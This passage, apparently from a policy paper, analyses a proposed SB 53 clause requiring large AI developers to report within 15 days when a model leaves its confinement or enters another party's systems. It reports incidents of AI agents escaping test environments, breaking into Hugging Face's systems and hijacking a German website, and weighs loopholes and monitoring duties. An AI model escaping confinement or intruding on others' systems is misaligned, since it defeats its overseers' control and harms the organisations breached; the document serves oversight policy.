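*A large frontier developer must report within 15 days of having reason to believe that an AI model it was testing or using itself left the environment to which the developer had confined it, or entered another party's computer system without permission.*

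The clause applies during tests, and nobody has to show deception, harm or an increased risk of catastrophe. It also covers any AI model, because at least one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model under the current definition.

OpenAI's agents left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, and either act alone meets the condition. OpenAI knew about the breach by 21 July, when it announced that its agents were responsible. Its report would have been due by 5 August, five days before the Assembly's hearing on the subject.

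| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's August wording | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Not covered, according to the state | Covered | Covered |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems during tests | Probably not covered | Covered if they could have exposed confidential information | Covered |
| OpenAI's agents hijack a German website | Not covered, according to press reports | Covered if they could have exposed confidential information | Covered |
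| A model escapes its test environment but enters no other system | Not covered unless it causes injury or meets the deception clause | Covered only if its conduct could have compromised someone's data | Covered |
| A thief steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A thief steals an employee's password | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

To cover the theft of weights, legislators would have to write a new clause and also remove the requirement of death or injury that they added in September 2025.

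The clause would probably not produce more reports than the state could handle. Anthropic found three intrusions in about 141,000 records of its tests. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and even a small office can read 80 short reports. But these numbers could grow quickly as companies use more agents for their own work. The words "testing or using itself" exclude cases in which criminals misuse a public model, and there may be thousands of those. Unfortunately, they also exclude cases in which a customer's agent breaks into a system on its own.

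The clause also has a loophole. If a developer never confines its models, they have no confinement to escape, so it would have to report only when they entered someone else's system. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar problem with duties that depend on a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company can avoid reporting by doing a less thorough one.

A developer also cannot report an attack it has not noticed, and OpenAI says it learned of this one only when Hugging Face told it. The clause would therefore need to come with a duty to monitor, which OpenAI asked for. Even then, a report in August would have added little to what OpenAI had already announced. The clause would have been more useful in May, when OpenAI detected irregular behaviour and its agents are said to have hijacked the German website. If the company had understood what was happening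 and reported it, officials could have asked about its test environment before the agents reached Hugging Face.

### Cost, over-reporting and rigidity

Writing a report takes a developer little time, but the monitoring behind it can take a lot of work. OpenAI said that better security for training and testing its models had required "substantial engineering work" (Fortune, 2026). This is a good reason to limit the reporting duty to large developers. Large developers themselves have a weaker case for exemption, because a company that tests agents for hacking ability needs to monitor those agents even if it doesn't have to report anything.

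Too many reports could bury the important ones, and a company in an emergency should put stopping the attack ahead of filling in forms. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a brief notice at first and a full report once the incident is over, and report less urgent events at regular intervals. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that a developer that searches hard for problems does not look worse than one that doesn't search. But anonymous reports make it harder to see which company keeps having accidents, so they suit minor events better than escapes.

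A law can also become outdated while companies still comply with it. The Carnegie report predicts that AI systems that automate AI research will create problems that SB 53 was not designed for. But a mistaken reporting rule is less risky than a mistaken ban, because even a badly chosen reporting requirement gives legislators some evidence for correcting it. Delaying a repair also lets the gap spread, since other states copy California's laws, and a repair in California would not close the same gap in New York and Illinois.
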